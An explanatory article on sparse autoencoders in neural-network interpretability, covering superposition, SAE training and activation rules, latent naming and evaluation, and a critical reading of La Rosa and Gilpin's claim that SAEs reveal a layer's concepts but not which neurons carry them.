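# What sparse autoencoders show about a layer, and why they do not assign concepts to individual neurons

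## Neurons, layers and the claim to be tested

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It represents the activity of one layer as a short list of active items from a long learned dictionary, and people can name many of those items, such as "table" or "Arabic script". SAEs are a tool of interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute. Researchers adopted them largely because the older approach, reading a network one neuron at a time, often gives muddled results. But the list describes the layer, and it is not obvious what people can learn from it about individual neurons. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) claim in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* that an SAE reveals which concepts a layer has learned, but not which neuron recognises each concept or how the concepts line up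 in space within a neuron.

### Neurons, activation vectors and channel maps

A neural network computes in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of input numbers by learned weights and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A *neuron* is one coordinate of the resulting list, and its *activation* is the value of that coordinate for a given input. The neuron "fires" when its activation exceeds a threshold that the researcher has chosen. A layer's *activation vector* is the list of all its neurons' activations.

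In an image network, a convolutional layer applies each set of weights, called a channel, at every position of a grid laid over the picture, producing a map of values. The usual convention counts a channel and its map as one neuron. A layer with 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid therefore has 512 neurons, and for each picture it produces 49 activation vectors of 512 entries. La Rosa and Gilpin stretch each map to the size of the picture to compare it with annotations pixel by pixel. They count a neuron as firing wherever its value falls within a chosen range, commonly the highest 0.5% of its activations.

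A transformer, the design behind today's language models, takes in a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and activation vectors can be taken from several places inside it. One is the *residual stream*, a running total for each token that every block of the network reads and adds its output to. Another is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, inside each block, which expands the vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and shrinks it again; the expanded values are the *MLP activations*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained their SAEs on the 512 MLP activations of a one-layer transformer in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and mention the residual stream as another possible site.

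Whether it makes sense to ask "which neuron?" depends on the site. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If we apply an invertible linear transformation to every embedding and build its inverse into the weights that follow, the network's outputs stay exactly the same, but each coordinate now means something different. The original coordinates were therefore not special. A nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately removes this freedom to change coordinates. It gives the layer what Elhage and colleagues call a *privileged basis*, a coordinate system singled out by the network's own computation. They usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in such a basis, such as MLP activations and convolutional channels after a ReLU. The residual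 stream also has coordinates, but as with the embeddings, a claim about one of them may depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

An SAE has hidden units of its own, and some papers call these neurons too. Bricken and colleagues write of "dead neurons" in the autoencoder, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" for SAE units throughout its abstract. The unambiguous name for an SAE unit is *latent*. If a latent responds to tables, that is a fact about the SAE's dictionary and doesn't establish which neurons of the original network respond to tables.

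### Directions, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A *direction* is a pattern of values across the neurons of a layer. In a layer of three neurons, the second neuron alone is the direction (0, 1, 0). "Table" might instead lie along (0.6, 0, 0.8), so a table in the input would raise the first and third neurons together, in a 3 to 4 ratio. Elhage and colleagues call a representation *linear* when each feature of the input has a direction and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen".

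If every feature lay along a neuron's axis, we could interpret a layer one neuron at a time. Some neurons in image models do represent a single feature, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of the vision network InceptionV1. Many others are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues judge that neurons that respond to a single feature are rare in large language models.

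The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed that this can happen in small artificial networks. Their networks compress a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstruct the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. When features are present nearly all the time, the trained network represents only the m most important ones, in perpendicular directions. As features become rarer, it represents more than m of them in directions that are no longer all perpendicular, at first by arranging features in opposite pairs.

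A small example shows why it matters that features are rare. Suppose a single number stores two features as h = x₁ − x₂, and the network reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, the network reads back 0.8 and 0, which is exact. If both are 0.8, h is 0 and both features are lost. If each feature occurs independently in 10% of inputs, both occur together in only 1%, while exactly one occurs in 18%. The network can therefore represent an extra feature with only occasional errors, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. As a result, h responds to two unrelated features.

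A neuron can become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues had tried to build models without superposition, and this result helped persuade them that doing so would not produce neurons that each respond to a single feature.

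Researchers disagree about how far all this discredits the single neuron as a unit of analysis. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, present dictionary methods such as SAEs as a promising alternative to explanations that superposition can undermine. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of building blocks as SAEs do.

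### Three questions about a dining room

Suppose a network that classifies scenes receives photographs of dining rooms, and someone wants to know how one of its layers handles tables. The *layer question* is whether the layer's activation vectors represent "table" in a form one can pick out, such as a direction. The *neuron question* is which neuron or neurons respond to "table". The *place question* is whether such a neuron fires on the table's own pixels or elsewhere in the picture.

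A layer can represent a concept that no single neuron represents, for example when the direction for "table" is spread over forty neurons. A neuron may also react reliably to pictures that contain a table but fire on the chairs or the overhead lamp, because dining rooms tend to have all three. A rise in the neuron's peak value when a table is present does not rule this out.

La Rosa and Gilpin give a real example, neuron 56 of an image network. Their method finds a *compositional explanation*, a logical formula over concepts whose annotated regions overlap as closely as possible with the regions where the neuron fires. The lay summary of *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* gives "water AND NOT blue" as an example. For neuron 56, the formula picks out tables or chairs in a dining room. They contrast this with CLIP-Dissect, a method by Oikarinen and Weng that keeps a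 single value per picture, such as the neuron's maximum activation, and finds the concept that correlates best with those values. CLIP-Dissect labels neuron 56 "inn, indoor scene", and its next candidates include a hunting lodge and a hotel breakfast area. Both labels may be correct. CLIP-Dissect can be used to answer the neuron question but not the place question, because it discards the positions where the neuron fires.

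### The claim and its wording

La Rosa and Gilpin posted their paper in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. The paper is about a search algorithm for compositional explanations, and it discusses SAEs in an appendix that distinguishes these explanations from related methods. They write that the sparse representation covers the layer as a whole "without distinguishing between information recognized by individual neurons". An SAE therefore lets us infer that the layer has learned concepts such as table, chair and room, but it "cannot tell us exactly which individual neuron recognizes each of them", or "whether they are spatially aligned within individual neurons". They add that an SAE typically does not help to identify complex relationships between the concepts "without external analysis tools".

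La Rosa and Gilpin report no experiment that tests this claim. They give CLIP-Dissect's output for neuron 56, but no SAE result for that neuron or its layer. They describe their paper as theoretical, say that no established protocols exist for comparing these families of methods, and leave the connections between them to future work. They also say that the families have traditionally been considered complementary rather than competing. The claim is therefore an inference from what each method is built to produce. It may well be right, but the support has to come from the structure of SAEs and from other people's experiments.

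The phrase "exactly which individual neuron" also implies that there is a single neuron for a concept such as "table". If a layer holds "table" in superposition, no method could name one neuron for it, and it would be fairer to ask for a list of neurons with weights. La Rosa and Gilpin acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that their formulas capture superposition only in part, within limits such as the maximum length of a formula. "Recognizes" could mean that a neuron fires when tables appear, or that it carries some share of the layer's "table" direction, which it could do without ever firing strongly for a table.

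"Spatially aligned" also has two readings. It can describe a neuron and a concept, meaning that the region where the neuron fires matches the region that annotators marked "table". It can also describe two concepts, meaning that "table" and "wood" cover the same spots inside the region where the neuron fires. La Rosa and Gilpin illustrate overlap with a strip of six positions, which we can use to distinguish the two readings by naming its unnamed concepts after those in the dining room.

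| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Table" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Wood" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Brown" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of positions two regions share divided by the number that at least one of them covers. "Table" and the neuron share two of the five positions they cover between them, for an IoU of 0.4. "Brown" also scores 0.4, and "wood" scores 0.5. Within positions 1 to 3, where the neuron fires, "table" and "wood" cover the same positions despite their different scores, while "table" and "brown" share only one position despite their equal scores. Two concepts' IoU scores with a neuron therefore don't determine how closely the concepts match each other where it fires, and that match doesn't determine the scores.

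The grammar of the sentence favours the reading about two concepts, since "they" refers back to the list. But La Rosa and Gilpin probably mean a neuron and a concept, because they define spatial alignment that way from the abstract on, and in the same appendix they criticise rival methods for failing to measure alignment "between activations and the locations of concepts". Either reading requires regions marked "table". In their own method these come with the dataset or from a separate model, so a need for outside annotation cannot be what distinguishes SAEs.

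Finally, "cannot" could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the SAE's *output* lacks the answer, because the sparse code, which lists the latent values for one input, has no entries for neurons. A stronger claim is that the whole *trained SAE* lacks it, including the weights. One reason to doubt this for the neuron question is that the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues store each dictionary item as a vector over the layer's neurons. The strongest claim, which a single working procedure would refute, is that *no added analysis* could supply the answer, even with the SAE, the original activations and a set of annotated pictures.

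La Rosa and Gilpin do not specify which claim they intend. Their premise is about the sparse representation, which suggests the weakest claim, while their conclusion is about SAEs in general. They probably would not defend the strongest claim, because they allow for external analysis tools, though only for relationships between concepts. The answer may also differ between neurons and places. If an SAE applies one dictionary at every position of every picture, its weights could contain a good deal of information about which neurons go with "table", but none about where the table stands in a particular photograph.

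## How a sparse autoencoder turns a layer into a dictionary

To train an SAE, researchers run a finished network on a large body of data, keeping the network's weights fixed, and record one layer's activation vectors. The SAE trains only on these vectors. Bricken and colleagues ran their one-layer transformer on 40 million passages of text, took the MLP activation vectors at 250 tokens of each passage, and shuffled them so that every training batch drew on many different passages. This gave them 10 billion vectors, and they trained on about 8 billion. They judged that more data made the latents sharper and easier to interpret.

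Other teams prepare the vectors differently. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 500 million vectors by default, leaves out the special token that opens each text, and discards any vector more than ten times as long as a reference length. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenAI's GPT-2 small and GPT-4. They rescaled every vector to length 1, so their SAEs received each vector's direction but not its original length.

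### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two parts. The *encoder* turns an activation vector x into a list of latent values f, and the *decoder* tries to rebuild x from that list. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

The encoder first subtracts from the activation vector a fixed vector b, which is initialized to a kind of average of the data. The matrix Wₑ has one row for each latent, with one weight for each neuron. To compute a latent's *pre-activation*, the encoder multiplies each weight in the latent's row by that neuron's shifted activation, adds up the products, and adds the latent's bias from bₑ. The ReLU then sets negative pre-activations to zero, so a latent is active only when the activation vector matches its row closely enough.

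The decoder computes

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

where m is the number of latents. It starts from b and adds the *feature direction* dᵢ of each active latent, multiplied by the latent's value. The feature directions are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, and together they form the *dictionary*. Each one is a vector over the layer's neurons, like the "table" direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) in the three-neuron layer described earlier.

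Training adjusts both parts to reduce a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over the neurons. The second is the *L1 penalty*, which grows with the sum of the SAE's latent values and so pushes most of them to zero. The researchers choose λ, and a larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jumping Ahead* that an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its encoder weights and enlarging its feature directions to match, without changing the reconstructions or the number of active latents. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by fixing every feature direction at length 1.

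An SAE usually has more latents than the layer has neurons, which makes its dictionary *overcomplete*. If a layer holds its features in superposition, a dictionary with one entry per neuron would be too short to list them all. The number of latents divided by the number of neurons is the *expansion factor*. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256 and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents for 512 neurons, a factor of 8. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives 16, 32 and 64 as typical factors and uses 32, which produced 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

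### Two neurons and three latents

A layer with two neurons and an SAE with three latents make an example small enough to work out by hand. Let the feature directions be d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Let the encoder's rows be the same three vectors, so that the encoder is the transpose of the decoder, and let all biases be zero. Suppose also that the layer builds its activation vectors from these same directions.

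| Features present | Activation vector x | Pre-activations | Sparse code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second at 2 | (−1, 1.732) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.732) |
| First and second at 1 | (0.5, 0.866) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.433) |
| All three at 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

When only the second feature is present, the second latent's pre-activation is (−0.5)(−1) + (0.866)(1.732) = 2. The other two pre-activations are −1, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the code is exact. When the first two features are present together, the encoder activates the right two latents but at half the correct values, so the reconstruction has the right direction but half the right length. When all three are present, their directions cancel, leaving no trace of the features in the layer's activations.

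*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general formula behind these numbers. When directions have length 1, a latent's pre-activation is the true strength of its feature plus, for every other feature present, that feature's strength multiplied by the dot product of the two directions. Here every pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, so both pre-activations in the second row of the table are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

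As with the two features that shared a single number earlier, such errors stay occasional as long as features rarely occur together, but better weights could not remove them entirely. When only the first feature is present, the first latent should return 1 if the feature's value is 1 and 2 if it is 2. This requires a total bias of zero and a row whose dot product with d₁ is 1. For the latent to still return 1 when the second or third feature is also present, the row's dot products with d₂ and d₃ must both be 0. But the three directions add up to zero, so the three dot products must also add up to zero, whereas these add up to 1.

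Classical *sparse coding* avoids this limit by searching for the best code separately for each input, and for x = (0.5, 0.866) it would find (1, 1, 0) or something very near it. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains that an SAE replaces this search with a single pass through one hidden layer. Bricken and colleagues accepted this cruder method because it can handle billions of vectors and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like a language model's MLP layers, so its ability to extract features should be similar.

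The example also shows why the loss needs a sparsity term. Because the three directions sum to zero, adding the same amount to all three latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The codes (0, 2, 0), (1, 3, 1) and (5, 7, 5) all rebuild (−1, 1.732) perfectly, so they all have zero squared error. Their L1 penalties are 2λ, 5λ and 17λ, so the first has the lowest loss. The latents also need to be nonnegative. The vector (0.5, 0.866) equals −d₃, so if latents could be negative, the code (0, 0, −1) would have a lower L1 penalty than the correct code, which uses two latents.

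Preferring short codes can also merge separate features. Suppose the first two features always occurred together and at equal strength. A single latent with the direction (0.5, 0.866) could then represent the pair at half the penalty of two separate latents, so training would favour it. Zhao points out more generally that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. If every table in the data came with chairs, the dictionary might well have one entry for both.

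Researchers rarely force the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ and found that the trained weights did differ. Three of their latents respond to different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text, and have similar feature directions. Their encoder rows are also similar, but less so, which helps the SAE tell the three kinds of string apart. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose replication appears with the paper, measured the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder row and its feature direction, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median was only 0.5. Each latent therefore has two sets of weights over the neurons, one for detecting its feature and one for rebuilding the activation vector.

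### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty makes active latents smaller than the values that would reconstruct the activation best, an effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose an activation vector lies exactly along one feature direction at strength 2. The best latent value f minimises (2 − f)² + λf, which gives f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, f is 1.8, although 2 would reconstruct the vector exactly. Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained SAEs by fixing which latents were active and then finding the values that reconstructed best. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the values tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had reduced them.

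Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe a related problem. A latent's pre-activation may be high when its feature is present and low, but still above zero, when it is absent. A plain ReLU lets these false alarms through. Lowering the bias silences them, but it also lowers every correct value. Both problems come from using one operation to decide whether a latent is active and how active it is, and newer SAEs separate the two decisions. Here is what each rule does to the pre-activations 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.5:

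| Rule | Resulting code |
|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0) |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 0.4 | (1.6, 0.5, 0, 0) |
| TopK with k = 1 | (2.0, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU with threshold 0.4 | (2.0, 0.9, 0, 0) |

*TopK* keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues introduced it to language-model SAEs, which let them drop the penalty and train on squared error alone. They acknowledge the drawback that every token gets the same number of active latents, however simple or complicated it is. The BatchTopK variant relaxes this. As *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it pools the pre-activations of a batch of B vectors and keeps the largest kB, so some vectors can have more active latents than others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so a vector's code no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

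*JumpReLU* gives each latent its own threshold. Values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues combine it with a penalty on the number of active latents, known as L0, which does not depend on how large their values are. A tiny change to a threshold usually leaves this count unchanged, so the training procedure has no slope to follow. Over many inputs, though, raising a threshold slightly switches the latent off in a few cases, and each one lowers the count by one and changes the reconstruction error. They estimate this trade-off from the inputs whose pre-activations lie in a narrow window around the threshold, and move the threshold accordingly.

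Different groups' comparisons favor different rules. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gave the best overall balance of sparsity and reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, testing on Gemma 2 9B, found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that such results depend on the training and evaluation protocol. JumpReLU has become a common choice for large public collections. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models, citing a slight advantage in earlier tests.

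The choice of activation function also affects which concepts an SAE can find. Hindupur and colleagues show that with ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active for every vector on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. TopK keeps only the k most active latents, which lets it pick out concepts by angle, but a fixed k suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may need different numbers, since some lie along a single direction while the days of the week appear to form a circle in a plane. Hindupur and colleagues also found in experiments that different kinds of SAE recovered different concepts, so the list of concepts an SAE produces for a layer depends partly on the SAE's design.

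### Dead latents

Many latents stop firing during training and never recover. A latent that is inactive on every input contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the ordinary loss gives it no training signal. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. A dictionary can therefore have far fewer entries in use than its nominal size.

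Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by *resampling*. At four points in training, they found the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and gave each one a new feature direction copied from an input. They chose these inputs at random, strongly favoring ones that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which uses the same kind of loss, describes it as training dead latents to help reconstruct the error left by the active ones. With the transposed encoder and the auxiliary loss, only 7% of the latents were dead in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

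Such percentages are hard to compare because the definition of "dead" varies. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the threshold at 256,000 examples. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would usually count as dead under the second rule and alive under the first. Bricken and colleagues also found a cluster of latents that fire on about one token in ten million. They could interpret almost none of these latents and suspect that the cluster is a by-product of training.

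### How a latent gets its name

After training, a latent has an index, an encoder row, a bias and a feature direction, but no name. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature, for example, was at first only number 3450. To name a latent, researchers run a large amount of data through the network and the SAE, collect the inputs that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what they have in common. Inputs that activate it weakly or not at all help show where the pattern stops.

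Because there are thousands of latents to describe, researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2. For each latent, they gave it 49 examples, with activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 9. Ten examples came from the top of the latent's activation range, 24 came from lower levels, and five were random. The last ten contained the tokens that most activate the latent, but in other contexts. They also gave Claude the next tokens that the latent makes more or less likely. Claude then wrote a short description of the latent.

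Claude then tested the description in a fresh conversation, where it received the description and 60 new examples with the activations left blank, and predicted the missing values. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Twenty of the 60 examples again showed the tokens that most strongly activate the latent out of context, to catch descriptions that mention the right word but not the context in which it activates the latent.

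This precaution matters because a description that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automated method gave a high score to a description that included every instance of "stop", since it mostly checked whether the description covered the cases where the feature fired. They warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

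Even a good name can describe a latent imprecisely. "Arabic script" is a reasonable name for latent 3450, but in the examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, the latent did not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", the equivalent of "the", and another latent fired in exactly those places. The name therefore doesn't imply that latent 3450 fires wherever the script appears, or that no other latent fires on it.

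Researchers can also start from a concept and look for its latent. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks on properties such as sentiment and language. For each task, they fitted a simple classifier to each latent to find the one that best predicted the labels. These human labels are used only after the dictionary is complete, and neither method of naming changes the SAE's weights.

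### One vector per token, image position or picture

An SAE processes one vector at a time, and researchers must choose what that vector represents. In a language model, it is normally one token at one layer. The SAE's only information about neighbouring tokens is what the network has already mixed into that token's vector.

Researchers can apply an SAE to a convolutional layer in two ways. For the layer described earlier, with 512 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, they can encode each position's vector separately, which gives 49 sparse codes per picture, all from the same dictionary. If they record where each vector came from, they can arrange a latent's 49 values as a map. Or they can *pool* the grid first, for example by averaging each channel over all 49 positions. The SAE then receives one vector of 512 numbers for the whole picture and returns one code.

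Pooling discards the positions before the SAE is involved, and it can also damage the code. In the example with two neurons and three latents, a picture might have two positions, with the first feature at one and the second feature at the other, both at strength 1. Encoded separately, the positions give the exact codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which average to (0.5, 0.5, 0). Averaging the activation vectors first gives (0.25, 0.433), whose code is (0.25, 0.25, 0). The two features never occurred at the same position, but pooling put them into the same vector, where they interfere. A photograph of a dining room has many features in different places, so its pooled vector is likely to be much less sparse than the vectors at individual positions.

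Whichever input researchers choose, standard SAE training uses only activation vectors. It has no concept labels, so the loss does not reward a latent for matching the word "table". It also has no annotation masks, the marked regions that La Rosa and Gilpin's compositional explanations depend on. Researchers using an SAE need the masks only to compare a trained latent with the annotations.

The loss also does not depend on anything the network computes after the chosen layer. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that a latent could in theory reflect a pattern in the data that plays no part in the network's function. But because the loss leaves out later effects, they can serve as independent evidence. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic script latent's contribution from the MLP activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters, although the SAE had not been trained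 to produce this effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an exception, end-to-end SAEs, which replace the reconstruction target with one based on the network's behaviour. This brings the later computation into training but does not add labels or masks.

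## What the dictionary shows about the whole layer, and how far to trust it

La Rosa and Gilpin take for granted half of their claim, that an SAE lets us infer which concepts a layer has learned. Suppose an SAE for the scene classifier's layer has a latent that someone has named "table". Before we conclude that the layer has learned about tables, the dictionary has to reconstruct the layer's activations reasonably well, or the latent may describe something else. The latent also has to be active on tables and on little else, or the name is wrong. "Learned" also suggests that the network uses the information, rather than merely containing it as the photograph's pixels do. If we treat the dictionary as an inventory of the layer's concepts, we also assume that the inventory is complete and that another SAE would have produced much the same one.

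### How well the dictionary rebuilds the layer

Researchers measure reconstruction in two main ways. *Explained variance* compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation vector. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. *Loss recovered* measures how much the error worsens the network's predictions. Researchers run the network as usual, then with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the layer's activations, and then with those activations set to zero. If the prediction loss were 3.0 in the normal run, 3.21 with the reconstruction, and 4.0 with zeros, the SAE would have recovered 79% of the layer's contribution.

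Bricken and colleagues reported the 79% figure in 2023 for their dictionary of 4,096 latents. Of these, 168 never fired in 100 million examples and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million, which left about 3,600 for the rest of their analysis. Their largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5%.

Those results came from a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the network. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance with an average of fewer than 300 active latents per token. But the share of dead latents rose with size, from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in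 the middle one and 65% in the largest.

Loss recovered can make a small dictionary look nearly complete. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small. The smallest had 768 latents, as many as the layer has coordinates, and recovered 91.5% of the loss. The largest had 98,304 latents and recovered 98.0%, though its squared error was less than half that of the smallest. The smallest SAE's score drops to 87.6% if the third run sets the activations to their average instead of zero. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading such percentages as the share of a layer that people understand. They expect a long tail of features, with each further gain requiring more features than the last.

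A dictionary can also reconstruct fairly well with the wrong directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activation vectors whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 of them to make each vector. Then they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct average sparsity, and checked whether each true direction had a close match in the dictionary. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (the last is a hierarchical variant) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with BatchTopK matching only 3 of the 3,200. TopK's success shows that the features could be recovered, so the other SAEs had learned different directions that still reconstructed the vectors fairly well.

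The results changed when Korznikov and colleagues made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real data. The frequencies ranged from about one vector in 16 to one in 300,000. All four SAEs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. If real layers behave the same way, a dictionary for the scene classifier is more likely to be right about tables than about chandeliers. Unlike these artificial features, real ones also tend to occur together, as tables and chairs do. Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make recovery even harder.

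### Whether a latent deserves its name

To find out whether latents are easier to name than neurons, Bricken and colleagues had Adam Jermyn rate both without knowing which was which. He scored 412 sets of examples from 162 latents and neurons. Each set came from one band of a unit's activation range, because many polysemantic neurons look consistent in their strongest examples, and their other meanings appear only at lower activations. The score depended on his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the examples and the tokens that the unit made more likely. The median score was 12 for sets from latents and 0 for sets from neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered a latent quite interpretable above 8. The gap is large, though it comes from a single rater who belonged to the team.

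Automated tests supported the same conclusion. Claude's descriptions predicted the activations of latents better than those of neurons. Bricken and colleagues also asked Claude to judge, from a description of a unit, which tokens that unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

A good name for a latent needs both *specificity*, meaning that the concept is present when the latent is active, and *sensitivity*, meaning that the latent is active when the concept is present. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the training data of Bricken and colleagues, but for 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic script latent is active. That share rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. Its sensitivity is lower because of the gap at "al-" mentioned earlier,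 and because it fires only on the last token when the tokenizer splits a letter into pieces. The latent's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with an automatic test for Arabic script. The same kind of comparison gave 0.55 for a Hebrew latent and 0.38 for one of the base64 latents. Bricken and colleagues attribute the last figure mostly to their test, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, and those have their own latent. They chose all these examples because the concepts were easy to check for.

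In Claude 3 Sonnet, many concepts are too abstract for such tests. Templeton and colleagues therefore took four latents with straightforward meanings and asked a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each latent's description fitted about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it. Nearly all of one latent's strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Its weaker activations included references to other San Francisco landmarks. A latent for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanics' instructions about which holes to put parts through. Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about this, because strong activations affect the network most and because setting weak ones to zero can improve specificity with little extra reconstruction error. They found it harder to measure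 sensitivity, or how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present, at scale. The evidence therefore better supports concluding that the bridge is present when its latent is strongly active than concluding that it is absent when the latent is inactive.

Most ratings also count every latent equally, although some supply far more of the activation than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measure a latent's *dominance*, its share of the total latent activation on an input. If only three latents are active, at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. They evaluated hundreds of SAEs with roughly 4,000 to 128,000 latents. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, those ten would make up 0.1% of an unweighted average, so the average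 rating would hardly change if all ten were impossible to interpret.

According to Zhang and Wang, the most dominant latents tend to be less interpretable and are more often near-copies of one another. They say such SAEs appear to have one meaning per latent but remain polysemantic in practice. In GPT-2 small, greater sparsity went with higher dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of SAE type and size, so making SAEs sparser may not help. These findings are a good reason to weight ratings by use, but they do not discredit the typical latent. In the median SAE, more than nine-tenths of the activation comes from outside the top ten latents.

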